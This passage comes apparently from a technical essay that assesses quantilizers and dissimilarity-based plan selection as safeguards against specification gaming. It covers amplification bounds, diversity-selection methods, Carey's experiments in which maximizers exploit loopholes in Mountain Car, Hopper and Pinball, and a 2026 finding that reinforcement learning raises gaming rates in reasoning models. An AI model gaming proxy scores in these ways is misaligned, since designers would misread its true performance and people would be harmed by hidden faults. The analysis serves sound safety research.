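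All of this depends on fixing the number of draws in advance. Suppose drawing instead continues until the shortlist holds three dissimilar plans. That takes about 100 draws on average, nearly all of them spent waiting for a plan from the exploit family, and the shortlist then always includes an exploit, which is selected a third of the time. The four-step procedure asks for *k* dissimilar plans, so to keep the benefit of filtering, it would have to accept a shorter list when the draws yield fewer than *k*.

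### No limit for shortlists the planner writes itself

If the exploit family is far rarer, with a base probability of one in a trillion, the 0.1-quantilizer's chance of picking it falls to one in a hundred billion. For the filter with 20 draws, the chance is at most one in five billion. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans will still list the exploit, and an equal draw among three plans will still pick it a third of the time, which amplifies its base probability by a factor of about 333 billion. For any limit *M* on this planner's amplification, an exploit family with a base probability below 1/(3*M*) will exceed the limit.

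Amplification can be high even without an exploit. If the *k* plans on a fixed shortlist have a total base probability of *Γ*, at least one of them must have an amplification of 1/*Γ* or more, because their final probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the shortlist is three particular programs that people would each write one time in a million, at least one becomes more than 300,000 times likelier than it was, however the planner divides the probability among them. This is true even if all three are harmless. Taylor's bound allows for the worst case, so it gives essentially no protection at that level of amplification.

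When one of the *k* plans is drawn with equal probability, any single plan still has at most a 1/*k* chance of being chosen. This limits a plan's probability but not how much the procedure amplifies it, and it protects users only if most of the *k* plans are honest.

Programs that plan for diversity usually generate a set of plans and then pick a diverse subset, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*. In one common method, the program finds a plan, excludes it, and searches again. Neither the generation stage nor the selection stage uses a trusted distribution of what people ordinarily do.

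### Selecting for distance and selecting outliers

A planner choosing a few varied plans from many candidates usually has distances between plans rather than ready-made families. *Diversity in Big Data* (Drosou, Jagadish and colleagues, 2017) reviews the standard selection methods. Max-sum selection picks the *k* items with the largest total distance between pairs. Max-min selection makes the smallest distance between any two chosen items as large as possible. One variant it describes sets a minimum quality and then maximizes diversity, which closely resembles steps 2 and 3 of the proposal.

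Suppose the families in the example lie on a line, with the common plans at 0, the less common honest plans at 3 and the exploits at 10, and ignore the small distances within each family. Max-min selection with two places takes a common plan and an exploit, so an equal draw picks the exploit half the time instead of a third. The other honest family is left out. *Fair Diversity Maximization via Local Search* (2026) notes that a highly diverse selection of data may also leave out a whole group. Max-sum selection with four places takes two common plans and two exploits, for a total distance of 40. Replacing one of the common plans with a plan from the middle family would lower the total to 37, so max-sum selects a second exploit rather than a different honest approach.

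Drosou and Pitoura (2012), in *DisC Diversity*, found much the same when they used several methods to choose 15 points from clustered data. Max-sum concentrated on the outskirts of the data. Max-min spread its choices better but missed the dense centers of the clusters. Drosou and Pitoura also didn't want a sample that follows the distribution of the data, because such samples tend to ignore outliers. That is a fair complaint for a shopper who wants to see the whole range of cameras, but ignoring outliers is most of the appeal of sampling for someone worried about rare exploits.

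In practice, max-min programs often use a shortcut called farthest-first selection, which starts with any point and keeps adding the point farthest from those already chosen. It guarantees at least half the best possible minimum distance, and no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Amagata (2023), in *Diversity Maximization in the Presence of Outliers*, considers data with *z* outliers, each farther from its nearest neighbor than the largest minimum distance that *k* normal points could achieve, and proves that a farthest-first selection of *k* + *z* points contains every outlier. To miss one, the method would have to choose a nearer point over a farther one, which it never does. Under those conditions with *k* = 10, a planner with five isolated tricks among its candidates would put all five on a shortlist of 15.

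Amagata's remedy is to exclude the *z* points farthest from their nearest neighbors as outliers. Pietracaprina, Pucci and Zanon (2026), in *Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification*, criticize one of Amagata's two algorithms because it excludes outliers only with a certain probability and can return too few points. Their own algorithm always returns *k* normal points, provided that a clear gap in distance separates the outliers from the rest. A planner could borrow this method, but it would need the value of *z*, and the method would exclude only isolated exploits. An exploit that the search has refined into fifty near-identical versions has very close neighbors, so the method doesn't treat it as an outlier and lets it in.

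Coverage, a different approach, requires the selected items to represent the ones left out. Worst-case coverage minimizes the distance from the most poorly represented item to its nearest selected neighbor. Under this rule, a single extreme outlier must be selected whenever there are at least two places, as Boehmer and Wittmann (2025) show in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*. Drosou and Pitoura's method has the same effect. It requires every item to lie within a radius *r* of a selected one, and selected items to lie more than *r* apart, so it must select a member of any exploit family that is more than *r* from everything else.

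Boehmer and Wittmann find that max-min selection, by contrast, need not include such an outlier. But it can leave the outlier out only when several selections tie for best. The outlier is farther from every other item than those items are from one another, so replacing any selected item with it can't reduce the smallest distance in the selection. At least one best selection therefore always includes it.

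Average coverage works better because it scores a selection by how close items are, on average, to their nearest representative, so one poorly represented outlier lowers the score only slightly. In a demonstration with artificial data in *Submodlib* (2022), a software library for choosing subsets, a rule of this type picked cluster centers first and the outlier last, while a sum-of-distances rule picked remote corner points first. *Dissimilarity-based Sparse Subset Selection* (2014) reports that choosing representatives tends to reject outlying candidates, but that requiring every item to be represented, outliers included, often leads to bad picks. It addresses this by letting the program leave some items unrepresented, at a penalty.

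One measure in the review by Drosou and colleagues also weights each topic by how common it is. If the three families have weights of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, using this measure to fill two places selects the two honest families, which cover 99% of the total weight. The exploit family gets in only if there is a third place.

Both methods rely on information about how common plans are to keep out exploits, and they are only as good as that information. If the candidates come from a planner's search and 90% of them are versions of one trick, average coverage will treat the trick as the center of the data and pick it first.

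### When the comparison changes

Suppose a shortlist contains *k* families, of which *e* are exploits. Choosing a family uniformly at random picks an exploit with probability *e*/*k*. A quantilizer that draws from all the acceptable plans picks an exploit with probability *s*, the exploits' share of those plans. The rule therefore gives a lower chance of an exploit than the quantilizer only if *s* is greater than *e*/*k*. In the table below, acceptable plans still make up 10% of the base distribution, and each exploit family has a base probability of 0.001.

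| Families on the shortlist | Exploit families among them | Equal draw from the shortlist | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 8% |

With one exploit family, the shortlist needs 99 honest families to match the quantilizer, and few tasks have that many distinct honest solutions. A longer shortlist isn't automatically safer. If a task has only two honest families and an unlimited number of exploit families, going from three places to ten raises the chance of an exploit from 33% to 80%, because every extra place goes to a new exploit family. A poor plan distance can also raise the chance when there is only one exploit family. If it counts using a different truck as a real difference, as some of the measures that Abdelwahed and colleagues tested do, versions of the same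 exploit can take up several places.

The dissimilarity rule becomes the safer option when exploits are common among the acceptable plans. Suppose the threshold is so high that the acceptable plans from each honest family make up only 0.0005 of the base distribution, while all the exploits still pass. Exploits are then half of the acceptable plans. A quantilizer restricted to acceptable plans picks an exploit 50% of the time, while sampling from a shortlist with one plan per family picks one 33% of the time. Neither procedure is safe at that threshold, and lowering it would help far more than adding the rule.

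Exploits can also be close to honest plans. In the programming example from the previous section, moving some work outside the timer might change only a few lines. Suppose the plan distance puts the exploits in the same family as the common honest plans, leaving two families. If the planner represents each family by its top scorer, an exploit represents the combined family and is chosen half the time. If it picks the representative at random in proportion to base probability, the chance of choosing an exploit is ½ × 0.001/0.071, or about 0.7%. That is slightly better than the quantilizer's 1%, because drawing equally between families gives less probability to the common family, which contains the exploits.

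Much of the work on diversification has a different purpose, so its methods are poorly suited to choosing a plan at random. Search engines diversify results because it is unclear which meaning of "jaguar" a user intends, and the weighted measure above was built to maximize the chance that the user finds at least one useful result. A list with two honest plans and eight tricks would do well by that standard if the reader could tell them apart, but a random draw from it would pick a trick four times out of five.

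## Quantilizers tested on three simulated tasks

The proofs about quantilizers assume that the agent can sample exactly from the base distribution. A real agent has to learn what people ordinarily do from a limited number of examples, and it may learn badly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tests how much of the protection remains in that case, using three simulated tasks, each given a proxy score with a loophole. It compares quantilizers trained on human demonstrations with a maximizer and with an imitator, which copies all the demonstrations regardless of score.

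### What the theory predicted

Carey treats a plan's true value as its proxy score plus a hidden effect, which is positive if the score misses a benefit and negative if it misses a harm. No agent can guarantee anything if hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad everywhere, so Carey assumes they average at least −*k* over the demonstrations. The reasoning is that a teacher who forgets to put something in the instructions should still get it roughly right when demonstrating the task.

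Which agent has the best guarantee depends on how large a single plan's hidden effect can be. Here *c* is a positive number, and the last column gives each agent's lowest possible expected true value.

| Hidden effect of any one plan | Best guarantee | Floor on expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most *c* | Quantilizer | Its expected proxy score − (*k* + (1 − *q*)*c*)/*q* |
| At least −*c* | Maximizer or imitator, whichever floor is higher | Highest proxy score − *c*, or demonstrations' average proxy score − *k* |
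| No limit either way | Imitator | Demonstrations' average proxy score − *k* |

The first row extends Taylor's bound, which is the case where *c* is zero. Allowing hidden benefits weakens the bound a lot. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer can lose at most 10 points to hidden effects if *c* is zero. If a plan can have a hidden benefit of up to 10 points, the 90% of plans that the quantilizer discards could add 9 points to the average, which would allow the 10% it keeps to average −100.

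By the same accounting, there is no reason to quantilize in the second row. Hidden benefits have no upper limit there, so benefits from the discarded plans can offset any losses among the remaining plans, and every remaining plan might carry the full loss of *c*. A maximizer risks the same loss and has a higher proxy score.

### Three tasks with a loophole

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, and the true value of a run falls by one with each time step. The proxy score adds up how far right the car is at each step. Reaching the flag ends the run, so the car gets a higher proxy score by staying on the hill without finishing. The experimenter played 901 runs by hand as demonstrations.

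Hopper is a one-legged robot. Its true value is the number of steps it lasts plus the distance it covers, and its proxy score is its average forward lean at the ankle. The proxy is fairly sensible, because designers of scores for simulated walkers have rewarded forward lean before, and it went with better performance in the human demonstrations. However, a maximizer leans forward and falls over. Carey and a student volunteer spent about four hours producing the 3,835 demonstrations, although the stated shares of 1,462 and 2,273 add up to 3,735.

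In Video Pinball, the proxy is the in-game score. A player can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely. Carey assumes the designer dislikes this trick, so the true score is the in-game score minus a penalty proportional to the share of time the ball spends between the bumpers. Because the penalty can only lower the true score, this is the only one of the three tasks where the theory gives quantilizers a guarantee. The 380 demonstrations came from an existing collection of Atari games played by humans.

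To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's move at each moment, a method called behavioral cloning. Carey trained the imitator the same way on all the demonstrations. The maximizers learned by reinforcement learning on the proxy score. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a learning algorithm that does well when it receives the true value, so a lack of ability can't explain the maximizer's failure there.

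Carey's text gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for *q*, but the results caption lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discrepancy matters because the only clear success came at 0.01.

### Results against two baselines

All three maximizers found the loophole and got high proxy scores but low true values. The quantilizers had higher true values than the maximizers on every task.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator than against the maximizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger *q* gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so a designer would have done better to ignore the proxy score and just imitate. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the maximizers in two of the three tasks.

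The results are also nearly the reverse of what the theory suggested, since the guarantee applied in Video Pinball but quantilizing succeeded in Hopper. This doesn't refute the theorems, because they compare worst-case guarantees, and an imitator with a weaker guarantee can still do better on a particular task. Quantilizing worked in Hopper because the demonstrations with the most lean also had higher true values, so copying them helped. More lean stopped indicating higher true value only in behavior that people hadn't demonstrated, such as toppling forward on purpose.

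Carey names two practical sources of error, both of which get worse as *q* shrinks. The quantilizer has only a sample of human behavior, and the trained network only approximates the distribution it should draw from. At *q* = 0.01, the network trains on about 9 demonstrations in Mountain Car, 38 in Hopper and 4 in Video Pinball.

In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy score rose as *q* fell, as it should when the network copies higher-scoring runs. Video Pinball showed no clear trend, which suggests that the network never learned to play like the people it was copying. Four games are very few for learning pinball from images. If the network did fail to learn, its poor result is due more to training than to loopholes.

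A robot experiment supports this explanation. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared cloning all of a robot's recorded runs with cloning only the best ones. On the hardest task, picking up and placing an object, the score was 0.818 with all the runs and 0.723 with the top half, which still left 304 runs. Cloning only the best runs did worse in all six comparisons across four tasks, though the differences were small relative to the spread in the scores. The study filtered and graded by the same score, so exploits can't account for the drop.

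Task length matters too, because a clone that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation its demonstrators never faced, where it is likely to make another. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) finds that keeping only the best runs can improve on plain cloning, but that the remaining shortfall still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under some conditions, offline reinforcement learning, which uses the recorded rewards to improve on the recorded behavior, has a shortfall that grows only with the square root of the number of steps. On a task a hundred times longer, its shortfall would be ten times larger rather than a hundred. But this method optimizes the recorded reward, so the original problem returns if that reward is a faulty proxy.

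The Hopper agents also departed from the quantilizer's definition by averaging movements instead of drawing them at random. For each joint, a network predicted how likely a player was to push one way, push the other way or do nothing, and the robot then made the average of these movements. If players pushed each way half the time, the robot's joint stayed still, which perhaps no player had done. Under Carey's theorem, an agent has no guarantee if it might carry out a plan that has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the theory doesn't cover the Hopper agent that produced the study's best result.

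### Random choice among squares on a grid

An earlier experiment, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, avoids the difficulty of learning from people because its threshold agent uses no demonstrations. The agent's base distribution gives every state an equal chance. The agent explores everywhere, then settles in a state chosen at random from those with a high observed reward.

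The guarantee for this agent depends on good states being common. Rewards run from 0 to 1, a share *ε* of states displays false rewards, and for any threshold *δ*, at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of all states must truly pay *δ* or more. In the worst case, every false state clears the threshold and is worth nothing, so the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

*δ* × (1 − *ε*/(1 − *δ*)).

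The best threshold is 1 − √*ε*, which gives a floor of (1 − √*ε*)². If one state in a thousand is false, the floor is about 0.94.

The experiment used a grid of 25 squares. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. The quantilizing agents competed with Q-learning, a standard method that seeks the highest reward, and with a "softmax" version of it that chooses actions at random but favors those with higher estimated rewards. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps each:

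| Goal squares | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false square. With two or four goals, the quantilizing agents did far better, but their observed rewards were about the same as Q-learning's, around 0.92, so no one could have identified the better agents from observed rewards alone.

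The three thresholds should have given the same results. Empty squares are below all of them, and the goals and the false square are above all of them, so the agent should choose among the same few squares whichever threshold it uses. Its average true reward should then be 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The last two figures fit the table well. But with one goal, the results for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 are much too low to be due to chance over 100 runs, so the program presumably differed from the written rule. Choosing one of the 25 squares at random would have averaged 0.128, about the same as the agent with a threshold of 0.5 and better than the one with 0.8.

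For one false square in 25, the formula recommends a threshold of 0.8, with a floor of 0.64. But the formula's condition requires at least five squares worth 0.8 or more, and the grid never had more than four.

Individual runs also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The agent draws once and then stays put, so in nearly every run it gets either about 0.9 per step or almost nothing. With two goals, roughly one run in three should end on the false square permanently. That is much better than Q-learning, which almost always ends there, but it is still a large risk for someone who plans to run the agent only once.

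### Where the idea stands in 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Carey's comparison with larger models. Machine-learning researchers use the same training step under other names. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it percentile behavior cloning, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes it as a common baseline whose results can't exceed the best performance in the data. But such comparisons normally grade an agent by the same reward that selected its training examples, so although they can show whether filtering raises the score, they can't show whether it keeps exploits out.

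Specification gaming remains a problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source language models and found that training them to reason by reinforcement learning increased the rate at which they gamed their tasks by 32% to 170%. Common fixes applied while a model is running didn't fully stop the gaming. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) follows Carey in building a task with a known gap between proxy score and true value, but it tests a constraint aimed at that gap. Unlike a quantilizer's bound, such a constraint covers only exploits the designer knows about.

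Google DeepMind is skeptical of limiting optimization in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, acknowledges the intuition that exploits take more optimization to find than the intended behavior does. But it expects a poor tradeoff, because weaker optimization restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless part. Carey's results neither confirm nor rule this out. The maximizer found a loophole in all three tasks, so limiting optimization did not reduce true value there. The results don't show how much it would reduce true value on tasks where the score is sound, but the robot experiment suggests that even mild filtering can hurt performance.

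### A dissimilarity rule that nobody has tested

None of these experiments required the options to be dissimilar. Carey's quantilizers kept the top demonstrations regardless of how similar they were, and the grid agent sampled from all squares above its threshold.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* does describe something close to such a rule, for agents that can't stay in one state and collect rewards, and so must choose among policies rather than states. Drawing at random from the high-scoring policies may not help, because a hundred policies might all get their reward from the same falsely rewarded state by different routes. The proposed agent therefore works out which states supply each policy's reward and collects policies for which these states don't overlap. It then picks one of those states at random and follows the policy whose reward it supplies.

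If one policy relies on a single false state and another on three honest ones, the agent follows the first policy a quarter of the time, however many other routes lead to the false state. Unlike the equal draw among families, this rule compares policies by where their rewards come from, so superficial differences don't count. It also gives more weight to a policy that draws on many states, since a few false states can't supply most of its reward.

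The guarantee still requires a limit on the number of false states, because the collection can include many tricks that each rely on a different false state. The guarantee can also be very weak. An agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewards gets little from any one state, so the threshold may have to be close to zero for any policy to qualify. The agent must also first estimate the value of every possible policy, which is feasible only for tiny problems. The paper presents the method for theoretical purposes only and uses the simpler agent in its experiments.

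## Planning programs that return dissimilar plans

Automated planning is the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Researchers have been building dissimilarity rules into general-purpose planning programs since 2007, mostly because users often care about things that nobody told the program. The program offers several different plans, and the user picks one. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) assume that a user is less likely to like two plans equally well if the plans differ in their actions or in the situations they pass through. The safeguard needs a similar assumption, that plans the program counts as different are less likely to share a hidden fault. Whether this holds depends heavily on how the program measures difference.

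### The diverse planning problem

A planning task consists of a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with a cost. In the diverse planning problem, the program has to find a set of *k* plans such that

- cost(*p*) ≤ *c* for every plan *p* in the set, and
- δ(*p*, *p*′) ≥ *d* for every pair of plans in the set.

Here *c* is the cost limit, δ is a plan distance between 0 and 1, and *d* is the smallest distance allowed. In another version, the user sets no *d*, and the program maximizes the smallest distance between any two plans in the set. If low cost is the proxy score, the version with a fixed *d* is the same as steps 1 to 3 of the four-step procedure, without the random draw.

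Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, in *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (2022), find dissimilar plans in two stages. A planner first lists every plan within the cost limit, leaving out plans that only reorder the steps of another, and a second program then selects *k* of them. They prove that this selection is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If each plan is a dot, and a line joins any two plans that are at least *d* apart, the program has to find *k* dots that are all joined to each other, which is a classic hard problem.

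They tested their planners on 1,192 standard tasks, counting a task as settled if a planner either found the requested set of plans or proved that no such set exists. When they asked for five plans, all of the lowest possible cost and at least 0.15 apart, their best planner settled 631 tasks and the better of two older planners settled 453. With 1,000 plans, their best planner settled 435 tasks. The better older planner settled 238, all of them by proving that no such set exists. A task may well not have many dissimilar plans that are all close to the best.

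A faster, greedy method repeatedly adds whichever plan most increases the set's diversity. It never took more than 1.2 seconds, while finding the best possible set took up to 1,760 seconds. It matched the best set in 106 of 176 tasks when only the lowest-cost plans were eligible, and in 63 of 129 when plans could cost up to 20% more. Like farthest-first selection, it tends to pick outliers.

### Plan distances

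Planning researchers have used six main kinds of distance:

- Action distance is 1 − |*A* ∩ *A*′| / |*A* ∪ *A*′|, where *A* and *A*′ are the sets of actions in the two plans. It is the share of all the actions that occur in only one of the plans.
- State distance compares the situations that the plans pass through. A situation is a set of facts *s*, and two situations are 1 − |*s* ∩ *s*′| / |*s* ∪ *s*′| apart. The program averages this over all the steps, and a plan that finishes early stays in its final situation.
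- Uniqueness distance is 0 if every action in one plan also occurs in the other, and 1 otherwise.
- Landmark distance looks at things that every plan has to do in one way or another. A landmark is a set of alternatives, such as "the parcel is in truck 1 or in truck 2", and every plan must achieve at least one of them. A simple version applies the action formula to the alternatives that each plan achieves.
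- Compression distance treats plans as text. If *C*(*x*) is the length of text *x* after a compression program has shortened it, the distance is [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)), where *xy* is one text followed by the other. Two similar texts compress well together, so their distance is small.
- Behavior features come from the user, who lists what matters, such as the number of trucks. Two plans count as different if they differ on at least one feature.

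The choice among these can decide whether a dissimilarity rule helps at all. Suppose a planner has to send a box of vaccine from a depot to a clinic, and its score is the fuel saved. The box has a cooler that runs on the truck's power. Switching the cooler off saves fuel and ruins the vaccine, but the score ignores temperature. These five plans all stay within the fuel limit:

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
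| Truck 1, cooler off | switch off cooler, load truck 1, drive truck 1, unload truck 1 |
| Truck 2, cooler off | switch off cooler, load truck 2, drive truck 2, unload truck 2 |
| Truck 1, cooler on | load truck 1, drive truck 1, unload truck 1 |
| Reordered | load truck 1, switch off cooler, drive truck 1, unload truck 1 |
| Padded | switch off cooler, load truck 1, drive truck 1, unload truck 1, sound horn |

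For the state distance, a situation consists of four facts: where the vaccine is, where each of the two trucks is, and whether the cooler is running. The next table gives each plan's distance from the first plan, "Truck 1, cooler off". The last two columns each use a single feature.

| Plan | Actions | States | Uniqueness | Landmarks | Feature: which truck | Feature: cooler during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
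| Truck 2, cooler off | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.80 | different | same |
| Truck 1, cooler on | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | same | different |
| Reordered | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | same | same |
| Padded | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same | same |

The two plans that ruin the vaccine use different trucks, so they are far apart by action distance even though the only action they share is the harmful one. Using truck 1 with the cooler on is much closer to using truck 1 with the cooler off. If the rule requires a distance of at least 0.5 and the planner picks the lowest-cost plans that satisfy it, it picks truck 1 with the cooler off, then truck 2 with the cooler off, and a random draw between them always ruins the vaccine. If the required distance is 0.9, the second plan is instead truck 2 with the cooler on, which shares no action with the first, and the chance of ruin falls to a half. Raising the required distance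 works only when plans are short, because two 15-step plans that share only one harmful step are 0.97 apart and would still satisfy the rule.

Uniqueness and landmark distance show no difference between the honest plan and its harmful twin. Uniqueness was meant to weed out plans that differ only by padding, so it also discounts an extra step that ruins the vaccine. Landmark distance compares only what every plan has to do, which doesn't include switching off the cooler.

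State distance seems to do better, since it puts the honest plan further from the first harmful plan than the second harmful plan is. That is partly an accident of timing, because the honest plan has no switch to flip and so runs one step ahead of the first harmful plan. If its driver first waits for one step, the distance drops from 0.60 to 0.40, below the 0.48 between the two harmful plans. Timing also affects the padded plan. Sounding the horn at the end adds nothing to the state distance, but sounding it at the start puts the plans 0.32 apart. By action distance, the padded plan would pass the 0.15 minimum that Katz and colleagues used in their tests.

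The compression distance between the two harmful plans should be small, because their texts differ only in whether the truck's name contains a 1 or a 2. That is the right answer, but it depends on the names. If the second truck were called "red lorry", the distance would grow. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) lists this sensitivity to naming among the problems with the measure.

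Only the cooler feature separates the plans by what happens to the vaccine. But a designer who knew to watch the cooler could have included temperature in the score. A feature can still be useful when the designer suspects that something matters but doesn't know how much, or which value is good.

The same confusion turns up in standard test problems. In 2023, Abdelwahed and colleagues compared two 15-step plans for moving crates that differed only in which truck they used. The action distance between them was 0.75, the uniqueness distance was 1, and the state distance was 0.21. The distance based on the order in which the plans reached their goals was 0. In another pair, both plans used the same actions but put the crates down in a different order. The action distance was 0, yet Abdelwahed and colleagues considered this pair the one with a real difference. A user who worries about the condition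 of truck 1 might instead see a real difference in the first pair and none in the second.

### Forbidding a plan and forbidding a behavior

Most planners stop at the first good plan, so a program has to make them continue. In the common plan-and-forbid loop, the program rewrites the task after each plan it finds, so that this plan and every reordering of it no longer count as solutions. The loop guarantees new plans but not very different ones. For example, after the program forbids the plan that uses truck 1 with the cooler off, the next plan may be the same except that it also uses the horn. A selection stage therefore has to follow.

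*Behaviour Planning* changes the program so that it forbids whole behaviors. The user first chooses features, and each combination of their values defines one behavior. In a task with planetary rovers, for example, a behavior could be "uses two rovers and collects the soil sample first". After finding a plan, the program works out its behavior and forbids every plan that has it. When no new behavior is left and the user wants more plans, the program looks for them within the behaviors it has already found.

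Abdelwahed and colleagues compared the two loops on 1,450 tasks from 41 standard domains, with 30 minutes for each task. They counted how many different behaviors each loop's plans covered, defining behaviors by plan length, resource use and the order of goals. The table shows totals for the tasks that both loops solved. For the older loop, it shows results from the strongest version, which picks the subset of its plans that covers the most behaviors.

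| Length limit | Plans requested | Tasks solved by both | Forbidding behaviors | Forbidding plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plans only | 5 | 183 | 812 | 653 |
| Shortest plans only | 1,000 | 50 | 41,029 | 8,877 |
| Up to twice the shortest | 5 | 61 | 297 | 255 |
| Up to twice the shortest | 1,000 | 28 | 9,383 | 5,875 |

With five plans requested and only the shortest allowed, the new program averages 4.4 behaviors per task, compared with 3.6. With 1,000 plans, it averages about 820, compared with 180. This measure favors the new program, which was built to find new behaviors, but that alone can't explain the gap at 1,000 plans.

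However, with five plans and the looser length limit, the new program solved only 65 tasks, while the older loop solved 603 even with the extra work of selecting for behaviors. Abdelwahed and colleagues blame the simple way their program translates tasks into logic. With 1,000 of the shortest plans, the new program solved 114 tasks and the older loop solved 67.

They also give an example in which ordinary distance measures rank two lists in the wrong order. Each list has three plans for the rovers. The first list covers two behaviors and the second covers three, but the first gets the higher diversity score from both action distance (0.81 against 0.55) and state distance (0.47 against 0.29).

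How well forbidding behaviors works as a safeguard depends on the choice of features. In the vaccine task, a loop that distinguishes behaviors by truck returns both plans that ruin the vaccine. If it distinguishes them by the state of the cooler, it returns one of those plans and an honest plan.

### Planning for several futures

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) applies the same formulation to scenario planning, in which an organization prepares for several possible futures. It defines the general problem as finding a set of at most *k* plans within a cost limit, using some function to score the diversity of the whole set, and either maximizing that score or reaching a threshold. Here a "plan" is a story of up to five events, with no goal. Two stories count as different if they end differently on the questions the analyst cares about, and the program returns one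 story for each ending it can reach.

In one example, the program started from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and had to predict which pairs would be at war. Each of the fifteen pairs could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. The program found eight that it could reach in five events. Five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States. By the start of 2026, the first three pairs had fought. The other two had not, nor had any of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight combinations. This is a good result, but Abdelwahed and colleagues knew what had happened when they built the model, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

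The failures are more relevant to the safeguard. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across the country by rail. The program could not include this in any story, because its model has no railway. It also missed the European factories that stopped production in January 2024, because that outcome takes more than five events. A diverse set can vary only in what the model contains, so if the model leaves out a harm, requiring more difference will not separate the plans that cause it from those that don't.

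The program also ignores likelihood, so a war between Iran and Ukraine gets one place in the results, just like the war between Russia and Ukraine. That suits readers who want to prepare for all eight endings. Ignoring likelihood would be a poor way to choose a plan to carry out, because it would favor unlikely options, just as an equal draw among families of plans favors rare exploits.

### A score that pays for difference

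*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2021), by Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues, is closest in motive to the safeguard. They observe that the objective a planner knows captures only part of what people want, so they propose a small set of policies (rules for acting in every situation) that all do well on that objective but behave differently from one another. A person then chooses from the set.

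Ghasemi and colleagues' method, like Kosoy's version of the quantilizer, works with Markov decision processes. They describe a policy's behavior by its occupancy measure *ρ*(*s*, *a*), the long-run share of time it spends in state *s* taking action *a*. Kosoy compares a policy's similar shares with those of a trusted reference policy, but Ghasemi and colleagues compare policies only with one another, so nothing keeps any of them close to ordinary behavior.

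The distance between two policies is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their occupancy measures,

JSD(*ρ*, *σ*) = ½ Σ *ρ* log(*ρ*/*m*) + ½ Σ *σ* log(*σ*/*m*), with *m* = ½(*ρ* + *σ*),

where the sums run over all pairs of a state and an action. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for policies that never do the same thing in the same place. If two policies spend half their time doing the same things and the other half on separate routes, the divergence is 0.5.

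The program then looks for the *k* policies that maximize

(average reward of the *k* policies) + *λ* × (average JSD over all pairs),

where the user sets the weight *λ*. The reward is the proxy score, and it counts as an average per time step.

Ghasemi and colleagues solve this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimizing a complicated function under simple constraints. It starts from *k* random policies and repeats the following steps:

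1. For each policy, work out how much the total would rise if the policy spent slightly more time on each combination of state and action.
2. Treat these amounts as rewards and find the policy that collects the most. This is an ordinary planning problem.
3. Move each policy part of the way toward that solution, as far as the total keeps improving.
4. Stop when the possible improvement is very small.

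Up to a constant factor, the amounts in the first step for policy *i* are

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *λ* × (average over the other policies *j* of log₂(2*ρᵢ* / (*ρᵢ* + *ρⱼ*))).

The added term is zero where all the policies spend equal time, negative where policy *i* spends less time than the others, and as high as *λ* where no other policy goes. Each round is therefore a full search for the highest score, with a score that rewards a policy for spending time where the others don't. The proof guarantees that the method settles at a point where small changes no longer help, but a better set may exist elsewhere.

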